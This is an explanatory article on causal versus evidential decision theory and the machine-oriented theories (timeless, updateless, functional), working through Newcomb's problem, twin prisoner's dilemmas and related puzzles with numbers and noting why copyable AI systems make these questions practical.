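# Acausal decision theories and AI alignment

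## Decisions that are correlated but do not cause each other

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it does not know what the outcome will be. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent considers only what its act would cause, whereas under evidential decision theory (EDT), it considers everything its act is evidence for, including facts that the act cannot affect.

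Most of the time this makes no difference. Studying for an exam raises a student's chance of passing and is also good evidence that she will pass. The theories differ when a choice is evidence about something it does not influence, such as a prediction someone has already made or the choice of a very similar agent. Acausal reasoning takes such correlations into account, and the theories that support it, including EDT, are called acausal decision theories. Philosophers studied these theories first, and AI researchers took them up because computer programs, unlike people, can be copied exactly.

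### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and guessed which it would do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this, and knows that the predictor is usually right, but does not know what the prediction was.

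| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each column. Yet one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000.

The problem is real only under certain conditions. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, requires that nobody can alter the boxes once the agent starts to deliberate, and that the predictor's accuracy holds for this particular agent, given everything the agent knows about itself. The second condition is easy to break. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and she says yes. If she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty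 before she decides. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so under both EDT and CDT she should take the thousand.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the twin version, the players are exact or near copies of each other. The 2026 research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* gives a convenient set of payoffs for a game between two copies of the language model Kimi. RL stands for reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

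| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +1 | −1 |
| Defect | +2 | 0 |

The numbers are the first player's points, and swapping the two players' choices gives the twin's. In effect, each player decides whether to give up one point so that its copy gets two.

Both puzzles are Newcomb-like problems, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines as problems in which an act provides evidence about the state of the world beyond its causal effect.

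### The two theories as formulas

Write A for the agent's act, a for a particular option, and U for utility. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines the theories side by side. Under each, an agent picks the option a that gives the highest value of:

- EDT: E(U | A = a), the expected utility *conditional on* the act
- CDT: E(U(a)), which other writers put as E(U | do(a)), the expected utility *under an intervention* that sets the act

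Conditioning on an act a means asking what is true, on average, in the cases where the agent does a. Those cases may differ from the others in many ways, and EDT takes all the differences into account. Intervening means imagining that the act is set to a from outside. One cuts the links from whatever normally determines the act, holds fixed everything the act does not affect, and works out the consequences. In Sjölander's causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's traits and its way of deciding to both the prediction and the act, but no arrow runs from the act to the prediction. Conditioning on one-boxing therefore changes the probability that the million is there, while intervening to make the agent one-box leaves that probability unchanged.

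Tossing a coin of unknown bias shows the difference between evidence and influence without any predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* points out that heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the next, although the first toss has no influence on the second. The same entry gives an older formula for CDT, from the philosopher David Lewis, that is easier to calculate with: EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a). Each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. P(K) is the plain probability of K, not its probability given the act. In Newcomb's problem, the only two hypotheses are that the million is in the box and that it is not.

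### Where the recommendations part

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. The expected values under EDT are:

- one-boxing: R × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000

When the predictor is 90% accurate, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000. One-boxers average more whenever the predictor's accuracy, R, is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

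For CDT, let q be the probability that the million is in the box. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. This difference does not depend on q or R, so an agent following CDT two-boxes however good the predictor is.

People's intuitions may not match EDT's threshold for taking one box. If the predictor were right only 60% of the time, EDT would still recommend taking one box, because the expected payoff is $600,000, compared with $401,000 for taking both. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes in that case, though Neal suspects that many would still take one.

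The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way. Let p be the chance that the twin makes the same choice as the agent. Under EDT:

- cooperating: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1
- defecting: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 2p

Cooperating is better when 4p > 3, or p > 75%. A CDT agent instead assigns a fixed probability q to the twin cooperating. Cooperating is worth 2q − 1 and defecting 2q, so defecting is always one point better, even against a perfect copy.

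Both thresholds follow from a rule that Lewis (1979) derived in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. The theories disagree once the estimated reliability of the prediction exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the small, certain gain divided by the large, uncertain one. In Newcomb's problem r is 1/1,000, so the threshold is 50.05%. In the twin game defecting gains a player one point for certain, while the twin's cooperation is worth two, so r is 1/2 and the threshold is 75%. Lewis concluded that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, where each prisoner's choice serves as the prediction of the other's.

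When the players are language models, p depends on how much the model already knows about its own habits, so having the same weights (the numbers set by training) and the same prompt does not by itself settle what EDT recommends. Two such copies have the same *probability* of cooperating, but each answer also involves a random draw. If a model knew it cooperated exactly 90% of the time, it would learn nothing about its twin from its own draw, and EDT would recommend defecting. The correlation comes from uncertainty about the shared tendency. Suppose the model thinks it equally likely that it cooperates 90% of the time or 10% of the time. If it finds itself cooperating, the first is now nine times as likely as the second, and the chance that its twin cooperates too is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, which is above the threshold. With tendencies of 80% and 20%, the chance is 68%, which is below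 it.

### What "acausal" means

These problems do not require any influence to travel backwards in time or jump across space. Neal stipulates that the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It examines the agent, forms an expectation and fills the box, and the agent's later thoughts do not change what is inside. Defenders of EDT can accept all of this. They claim only that a shared origin or shared reasoning makes one choice informative about another, and that a rational agent should use that information.

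Lewis observed that the prediction could come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice does not affect the prediction. He thought the best way to predict the choice was to simulate it, by putting a replica of the agent in a replica of the predicament and seeing what it does. The replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate or "a pattern of bits in a computer". It could also be fairly poor, because the threshold for predictive accuracy is low.

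A choice that reliably goes with another feels like control over it, which makes the relation easy to misdescribe. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a universe with two matching halves, in which his exact double throws a stone whenever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone the right way in his own. Leslie (1991) called this "quasi-causing" but added that it "is not true causation". Under functional decision theory, a later proposal, an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. This also requires no signal between the copies.

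### Why the question reaches AI

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that alignment is commonly defined as the process of making an AI's goals, values and behaviors consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Scientists do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so much research uses a narrower definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." Under either definition, alignment includes how an AI responds to correlated choices.

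Philosophers disagree about whether people ever face such choices. Arif Ahmed has written that no real person will ever face Newcomb's problem. Lewis replied to doubts of this kind by pointing to ordinary prisoner's dilemmas, which he called "deplorably common". In these, another person in the same predicament serves as a rough replica of the person deciding. But people are usually poor replicas of each other, and they can't easily tell how poor.

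Software is different because one can run many copies of an AI, erase its memory and inspect its source code, as Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024). *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) adds that an agent who has another's source code can simulate what the other will do. The predictor can be ordinary and imperfect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives two examples: a researcher who obtains an agent's source code and is good at predicting AI systems, and an opponent who matches one's choice 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, EDT would value cooperating with that opponent at 0.8 and defecting at 0.2.

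Agents can also come to resemble each other without anyone copying them on purpose. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe two ways this happens. Agents may share a creation process, as when many AI agents run on one base model, or they may arrive separately at similar solutions to similar tasks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general difficulty for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The agent may find several parts of the world that are roughly like itself, and it then has to decide which of them to treat as making the same choice it makes.

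Simulation can bring ordinary causation back in. If the predictor runs a faithful simulation of the agent, the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and if it is the simulation, its choice causally determines what goes into the box. Neal, who defends two-boxing in every realistic version of Newcomb's problem, argues that CDT itself recommends one-boxing in this version. Kovarik and colleagues consider two AI agents that watch a simulation of their own prisoner's dilemma before they play. With a single simulation they still defect, since an agent that has watched one knows that it is real. The result changes if the simulated agents also watch simulations, and so on down, with a small chance at each level (say 1%) that the device refuses to run another. Every agent must then suspect that it is inside a simulation whose result others will see, and mutual cooperation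 becomes a stable outcome even for agents that care only about their causal effects. An AI that cooperates with its copy may therefore be reasoning causally and suspect that it is being simulated.

The dispute over acausal reasoning and AI is about three questions. Is the reasoning coherent, or does it rest on a confusion between making something happen and learning that it has happened? Is it useful to the agents who adopt it and to the people who depend on them? Should alignment work allow for AI systems that reason this way, or try to exclude such reasoning?

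## Since 1969: causal against evidential decision theory

Nozick heard about Newcomb's problem from a mutual friend in 1963 and published it in 1969. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) reports his finding that people "divide almost evenly" over the answer, though nearly all of them think the answer is obvious.

Nozick presented the problem as a clash between two principles. Under the dominance principle, an agent should choose an act that does better than the alternatives whatever the state of the world. Under the expected-utility principle, as formulated by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the agent should weight each payoff by its probability given the act, as in EDT. According to the 2016 preface to the philosopher Ellery Eells's book *Rational Decision and Causality*, most philosophers in 1969 knew Jeffrey's theory. Nozick's puzzle therefore challenged the standard view.

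Dominance reasoning needs a restriction before anyone can rely on it. A student might argue that she will either pass or fail, and that either way she would be happier not having studied. Her mistake is to ignore that studying affects whether she passes. In Newcomb's problem, one can even make the dominance argument disappear by sorting the possibilities according to whether the predictor is right:

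| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither act does better in both columns. Nozick considered allowing dominance reasoning only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which would exclude it here. He decided instead that dominance applies when the act has no effect on which state obtains. It therefore applies when the states are the possible contents of the box, but not when they are whether the predictor is right, because the agent's choice makes a given prediction right or wrong.

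Two-boxers argue that the agent cannot affect what is in the opaque box, and that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever it contains, so she should take both. One-boxers accept both premises but deny that the conclusion follows, because they think an agent should also consider what her choice indicates about the box's contents.

Transparent boxes make one-boxing harder for evidential theorists to defend. Neal reports that advocates of both theories widely agree on taking both boxes when the contents are visible. An EDT agent who can't see the contents takes one box, even though she knows that if she looked inside she would take both, whatever she saw. She can reply that looking would give her information she lacks, and that without it her own choice is her best evidence about the contents.

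### The causal theories

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned the case for two-boxing into a general theory. Their paper, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, appeared in 1978 and again in 1981. In their theory, an agent weights each possible outcome of an act by the probability of the conditional claim that the outcome *would* occur if she performed the act. This favors two-boxing because she would be $1,000 poorer if she took only one box than if she took both.

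A one-boxer can also argue from what would happen: if she took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would be there. Lewis called such claims "back-tracking" counterfactuals because they involve revising the past to fit a hypothetical present, and he did not let them guide choice. CDT needs this exclusion because, without it, asking what would happen could give the same answers as EDT.

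In *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis (1981) proposed his own version of the theory, which uses hypotheses about how outcomes depend on acts. These hypotheses can include chances, so the theory does not require a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. Lewis thought that the causal theories shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. He objected that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which people act to get good news about things they can't control.

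### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers answer that they end up with millions while two-boxers end up with thousands, and ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational," so the opaque box was already empty when two-boxers chose.

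Lewis then tested whether this reply should convince his opponents. If a predictor can reward irrationality, he should be able to penalize followers of any theory, including EDT. Suppose he now leaves a million only for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational under EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, one-boxers will probably find a million, which makes one-boxing rational under EDT. The same problem arises if the choice is two-boxing. If the two choices are tied, neither is irrational, so nobody gets a million and two-boxing wins by $1,000, which means they are not tied after all.

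A predictor can announce a policy that leaves CDT agents poor, but no announced policy can do this to EDT agents, because they take the announcement into account. Lewis concluded that one-boxers could consistently treat the money as proof that their choice was rational, and that two-boxers could consistently reject this argument. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also argues that comparing winnings does not settle the debate.

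J. Dmitri Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* offers causalists a better answer than denying that wealth matters. In it, a two-boxer concludes that rationality shows in the wealth people *create* over the long run, which can differ from the wealth they end up with. A two-boxer adds to whatever the predictor left her by taking the $1,000 that a one-boxer turns down. This is a reasonable measure, but it treats the contents of the box as a starting endowment, which one-boxers see no reason to do. The wealth argument compares people who face different boxes, though, and two-boxers are always richer among people who face the same box.

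### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The best-known case against EDT is the smoking lesion problem, which involves no predictor. In the usual version, smoking is pleasant and does not cause cancer, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, that 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke, and that 50% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers get cancer, whether or not they smoke. Then 42% of smokers get cancer, compared with 18% of non-smokers. An agent who compares these figures and dreads cancer will give up smoking, although quitting does not lower anyone's risk. Most people think she should smoke if she enjoys it.

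Defenders of EDT reply that the agent has evidence about herself beyond the population figures. If the lesion leads to smoking by producing a craving, or "tickle", she can notice the craving before she decides. Among people with equally strong cravings, smokers are no more likely to have the lesion than abstainers, so smoking gives her no further evidence that she has it, and EDT permits smoking. Nozick made this point in a 1969 footnote to a similar example, about an inherited disease that draws people to academic life. He noted that preferring that life should be as strong a sign of the disease as choosing it.

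Eells generalized the defence. He argued that a common cause can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what these are, her act gives her no further evidence about the cause, and EDT agrees with CDT. The argument also applies to Newcomb's problem, where it leads to taking both boxes.

Neal illustrates the effect with a numerical example. Half the participants decide to take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and each then makes a random draw. The predictor can tell the groups apart but cannot foresee the draws. It predicts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second, so it is right 80% of the time. But a participant who knows she is in the first group also knows the million is there, however her draw comes out, so EDT favors taking both boxes.

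It is less clear whether deliberation always produces such self-knowledge. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, reviews an objection by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who modeled deliberation as a process in time. The agent starts with some probability of taking both boxes and raises or lowers it depending on which act currently has the higher expected utility under EDT. While undecided, she sees a strong correlation between her act and the million, so she moves towards one-boxing. As she becomes surer of what she will do, the correlation weakens, until the million is only 0.1 percentage points more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. The two acts then have equal expected utility, so she stops, nearly sure of one-boxing but not certain.

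Huttegger argues that the agent has no reason to stop there. Her act is still correlated with the contents of the box, so she could learn more by examining her own attitudes. In Skyrms's model the correlation depends only on how sure she is of her choice, whereas in Huttegger's it keeps shrinking as long as any remains. She may move towards one-boxing at first, but once the correlation is weak enough she reverses direction and becomes certain that she will take both boxes.

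This result depends on the agent being able to introspect whatever the predictor relies on. Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent with full self-knowledge could not face a Newcomb problem, but he wanted a decision theory to serve partly rational agents too. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of the theories, and that an agent moved by hidden factors does not act with "integrity", meaning purely on her beliefs, desires and decision rule. But he grants that an agent may reasonably think a predictor knows more than she does about how she decides. EDT may then still recommend taking one box. The tickle defence is therefore convincing for the smoking lesion, where the agent can feel the craving, but much weaker against a predictor who can examine things about her that she cannot.

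### Cases against causal decision theory

CDT has trouble when an act is evidence about its own effects. Gibbard and Harper (1978) discussed a man in Damascus who learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death's appointment book, written in advance from reliable predictions, names a city, and the man dies if he is there. As soon as he decides on either city, he has reason to believe that Death will be there, so the other city looks safer and, under CDT, he regrets his decision.

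In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan gave examples where following CDT seems plainly wrong. In his Psychopath Button case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he doesn't want to die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. If Paul starts out thinking that he is probably not a psychopath, CDT seems to imply that he should press it, but most people think he should not.

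Joyce (2012) assigns numbers to another of Egan's cases, Murder Lesion. You are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Killing him is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0, but a brain lesion that drives people to shoot also spoils their aim, and a failed attempt is worth −30. If q is the probability that you have the lesion, shooting is worth 10 − 40q. At q = 10% it is worth 6, so CDT appears to favor shooting. But the decision to shoot is evidence of the lesion. If it raises q to 80%, the value of shooting falls to −22.

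Joyce answers that before acting, a rational agent should take account of what her own leanings reveal and recalculate her estimate until it stops changing. Here that happens at q = 25%, where shooting and not shooting are both worth 0. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2021) argues similarly that Paul should end up undecided about whether to press the button and unsure whether he is a psychopath. This answers the charge that CDT tells people to do something disastrous, but it does not give the verdict most people want, that Paul should not press the button.

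Arif Ahmed, the leading recent defender of EDT, argues in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) that Egan's cases do not refute CDT unless Newcomb's problem already does. His own examples are meant to be stronger objections. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) discusses one he published in 2014. Suppose the man in Damascus can pay a dollar to have his city chosen by a coin toss that Death cannot predict. The coin would give him an even chance of living, and without it he will almost certainly die. But once he has followed Joyce's advice and deliberated until he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, each city seems to offer him an even chance for free, so CDT gives him no reason to pay for the coin.

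This example is harder for causalists to dismiss than the original Newcomb problem, because they can't say that someone reserved the reward for irrational people. The man turns down a cheap way to stop being predictable. Levinstein and Soares conclude that CDT recognizes too few kinds of dependence, and they use the case to motivate functional decision theory.

Another of Ahmed's examples has no predictor. In it, the past determines everything people do, and P is the claim that the past has determined that you take Bet 2.

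| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, and you cannot change the past, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But taking Bet 1 shows that P is false, so anyone who takes it loses $1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, respond to the challenge that deterministic cases pose to CDT. Fusco (2023) defends CDT against a related formal argument by Adam Elga and emphasizes the role of natural laws as predictors. If laws are predictors, a causalist can treat the bet as another Newcomb problem and accept the loss, as Lewis accepted the empty box.

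### The prisoner's dilemma and superrationality

To argue that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, Lewis first changed the payoffs. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it. Each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his $1,000, and neither can affect the other's choice. Newcomb's problem differs only in that the million depends on a prediction that the player will leave the thousand. Lewis argued that nobody has to make an actual prediction. The million only has to depend on a process that could be used to predict the player's choice, such as the choice of a similar person in the same position. On this account, the views that one should cooperate with a like-minded partner and that one should take one box are "one opinion in two guises", which Lewis rejected.

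In a 1983 column, reprinted in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1985), the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation. If a symmetrical game has one rational answer, he reasoned, all rational players will find it, so they will all cooperate or all defect. Since they do better if they all cooperate, cooperation must be the rational answer. He called this superrationality. In a passage reproduced in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, he denied that it involved "any mystical kind of causality" and described it as faith that reasoning is universal.

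A causalist can agree that all rational players reach the same answer and still think the answer is to defect. Hofstadter's argument also requires that each player should choose as if choosing for everyone, which Lewis denied.

Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends. Each made a single choice that applied against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. EDT favors cooperating only if each of the other players is more than about 71% likely to make the same choice as oneself. Each cooperator's choice matched those of only five of the nineteen others.

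He also invited his readers to enter a lottery for $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Anyone could submit any number of entries by writing the number on a postcard. Readers would have done best as a group if each had let a random draw decide whether to enter, with only a tiny chance of entering. Instead, some wrote numbers so large that the prize shrank to almost nothing. Neither game refutes superrationality as a claim about ideal reasoners, but both show that it is risky to assume clever people reason alike.

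### What philosophers think

Philosophers remain divided over Newcomb's problem. The 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, let respondents give more than one answer. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* cover 1,071 people and exclude 714 who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks the answers down by specialism.

| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
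|---|---|---|---|
| All who answered | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |

Another 31% of all respondents chose some other response. The specialists' preference for two-boxing is clear, though it comes from only 48 people. The arguments may have persuaded them, or people who already found causal reasoning natural may have been more likely to enter the field. The figures fit either explanation.

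### Two papers from 2026

Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because philosophers leave the predictor mysterious. He describes predictors that could exist today, which sort people into categories and predict from records of how each category has chosen. Suppose a contestant has just begun graduate study in philosophy, does not know what her fellow students think about the problem, and regards herself as typical of them. Her own choice is then evidence of what most of them do, and so of what the predictor expected. Neal argues that when the mechanism is this ordinary, she should see that leaving $1,000 behind gains her nothing. He takes the same view of the prisoner's dilemma and of voting in large elections, under the usual assumption that people care only about their own payoffs.

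Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and he takes CDT to recommend one box in that case. If the predictor ran several unreliable simulations, the participant might do best to choose at random. Neal concludes that CDT is right in every version of the problem. But a committed one-boxer could accept his whole account of the category-based predictor and still point out that one-boxers leave with more money. His argument about that predictor rests on an intuition about ordinary causes, which he hopes readers will share.

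Sjölander compares decision theories by imagining a policy-maker who can instil one in a whole population, and he scores each theory by the resulting average utility. In the smoking lesion problem, CDT does at least as well as EDT, provided that people's beliefs are accurate and the theory affects their welfare only through what they do. His own proposal, personal decision theory, does at least as well as CDT, because each person considers what the act would do for her in particular. If smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm 40%, everyone smokes under CDT, but only the 60% who would benefit smoke under personal decision theory.

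In Newcomb's problem, the theory a person follows may also affect the prediction. Let Δ be how much instilling CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. With CDT, the person gains $1,000 from the extra box but loses Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. Personal decision theory also leads to two-boxing, and Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats it the same way as CDT.

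The two papers are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. CDT does better when the predictor relies on old records about people's age or education, because such a predictor will not notice that someone has adopted a new theory, so Δ is close to zero. EDT does much better when the predictor simulates people's reasoning and therefore does notice. Neither result answers Nozick's question of whether a person already standing in front of the boxes should take one or both. The results shift attention to how the predictor works and to whether we are evaluating a single act or a way of making decisions. A programmer can choose a machine's way of making decisions before anyone predicts what it will do, which people can rarely do for themselves.

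## Since 2009: decision theories designed for machines

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) considered the paradoxes of decision theory from a machine's point of view. Dai, a computer engineer, posted the piece on LessWrong, a discussion site that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had started that year. He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and to a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data. He then asked how the algorithm should choose an output string.

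An AI that can edit its own code needs a decision theory that gives it no reason to switch to another. If it approves of a plan today but would refuse to carry it out tomorrow, it has an incentive to rewrite itself today. LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* warns that self-modification is inherently risky.

CDT fails this test. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a CDT agent who is offered two binding commitments. One binds her to take one box in Newcomb's problem and takes effect before the prediction. The other binds her not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem and takes effect before any cancer spreads. She accepts the first because it will cause the predictor to fill the box, and rejects the second because it won't improve her health. So by CDT's own standard, she has a reason to stop using CDT in future Newcomb-like problems. Some causalists,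 including Joyce, accept this and hold that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve "rational" for a way of deciding that its users have no reason to give up.

### From timeless to updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky's own answer was timeless decision theory (TDT), which he was discussing by 2009 and published in 2010. Under TDT, an agent treats her choice as the result of a computation that may also run elsewhere, for instance in a copy of her or in a predictor's model of her. She chooses the result that would be best if it occurred everywhere the computation runs. She therefore takes one box and cooperates with an exact copy.

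A TDT agent still updates on what she sees, and this costs her money in counterfactual mugging. Vladimir Nesov introduced this problem in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. In it, an honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it expects that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

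Paying now costs $100 and brings nothing, so CDT, EDT and TDT agents all refuse. Before the toss, though, each would have preferred to commit to paying, because that policy has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while refusing is worth nothing.

Dai's proposal, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), removes the conflict. A UDT agent keeps the probabilities she had before she observed anything. Seeing tails tells her only that she is deciding what to do on tails. She judges each option by its results in both the heads world and the tails world, so she pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* summarizes the idea as "You're all your copies at once."

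In 2010, Dai corrected a flaw in the original UDT. Suppose someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and has each choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they match. Under the original UDT, each copy considers only what to output on seeing its own number. Neither has any reason to favor A or B, so both may well choose A. Under the corrected version, UDT1.1, each copy first picks a policy, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, and then looks up its own case. The policy "A on 1, B on 2" earns each copy $10.

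McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over the possible histories E of the world, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E, supposing it implements f. The formula includes no observations. The agent first finds the best f and then applies it to whatever input it receives.

### Functional decision theory

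Yudkowsky and Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They presented functional decision theory (FDT) to philosophers as a cousin of CDT. Under both theories the agent imagines an intervention, but on different things. She picks the option a with the highest value of:

- CDT: E(U | do(A = a), x)
- FDT: E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

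Here x is what the agent has observed, P is her probabilities, and G is a diagram of what depends on what. A CDT agent imagines a change in her physical act, while an FDT agent imagines a change in the output of her decision procedure for input x and in everything that depends on that output. A CDT agent also discards the possibilities that x rules out, whereas an FDT agent, as in UDT, uses x only to determine which output she is choosing.

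The diagram G has to include a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two systems compute the same function, the behavior of both depends on that function. If one calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, any other working calculator will show the same, even one that aliens built on the far side of the universe. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are not linked in this way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

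This distinction lets FDT agents both take one box and smoke. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has in effect run the agent's procedure, so the agent compares an expected $990,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing. The smoking lesion does not run that procedure, so the agent's chance of cancer is the same whether she imagines smoking or abstaining, and she smokes because it is more pleasant.

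The same reasoning applies to groups. Suppose ten agents must each decide whether to spend $1,000 on voting, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. CDT agents who expect the others to stay home will stay home too, while FDT agents who know that they all reason alike will vote. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face such problems often, partly because programmers act on predictions of what their systems will do.

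Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT is unfinished. Nobody has a general method for working out the graph G from observation, and people disagree about whether it makes sense to suppose that a fixed function gives an output other than its actual one. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version in which the agent chooses policies, as in UDT1.1, but they present the simpler version because they think the difference matters only when several agents interact.

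### Three cases with numbers

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent gains nothing by paying, so she refuses. She can foresee this in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. Her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. FDT and UDT agents do pay, so their expected loss is only 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

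Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure. In both, a predictor provides something worth $1,000,000 only to people who will give up $1,000 after they have it. Many people would pay the driver but take both visible boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the vivid threat of death, or the feeling of betraying a rescuer, explains the difference. They add that an EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because the predictor knows she will take both boxes if she sees the money. An FDT agent has no reason to avoid seeing what is in the boxes.

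Counterfactual mugging comes out the same way: FDT agents, like UDT agents, hand over the $100.

XOR blackmail, which Levinstein and Soares use against EDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, separates the theories differently. ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) An agent hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. The letter arrives and explains all this.

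An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because given the letter, paying means that the house is sound and refusing means that it is infested. She therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. But if the chance of an infestation is 10%, someone who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound, and loses 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900 on average, while someone who would refuse loses $100,000. CDT agents refuse because paying cannot affect the termites. FDT and UDT agents refuse because a policy of paying doesn't prevent infestations and only makes them get the letter, and lose $1,000, when the house is sound.

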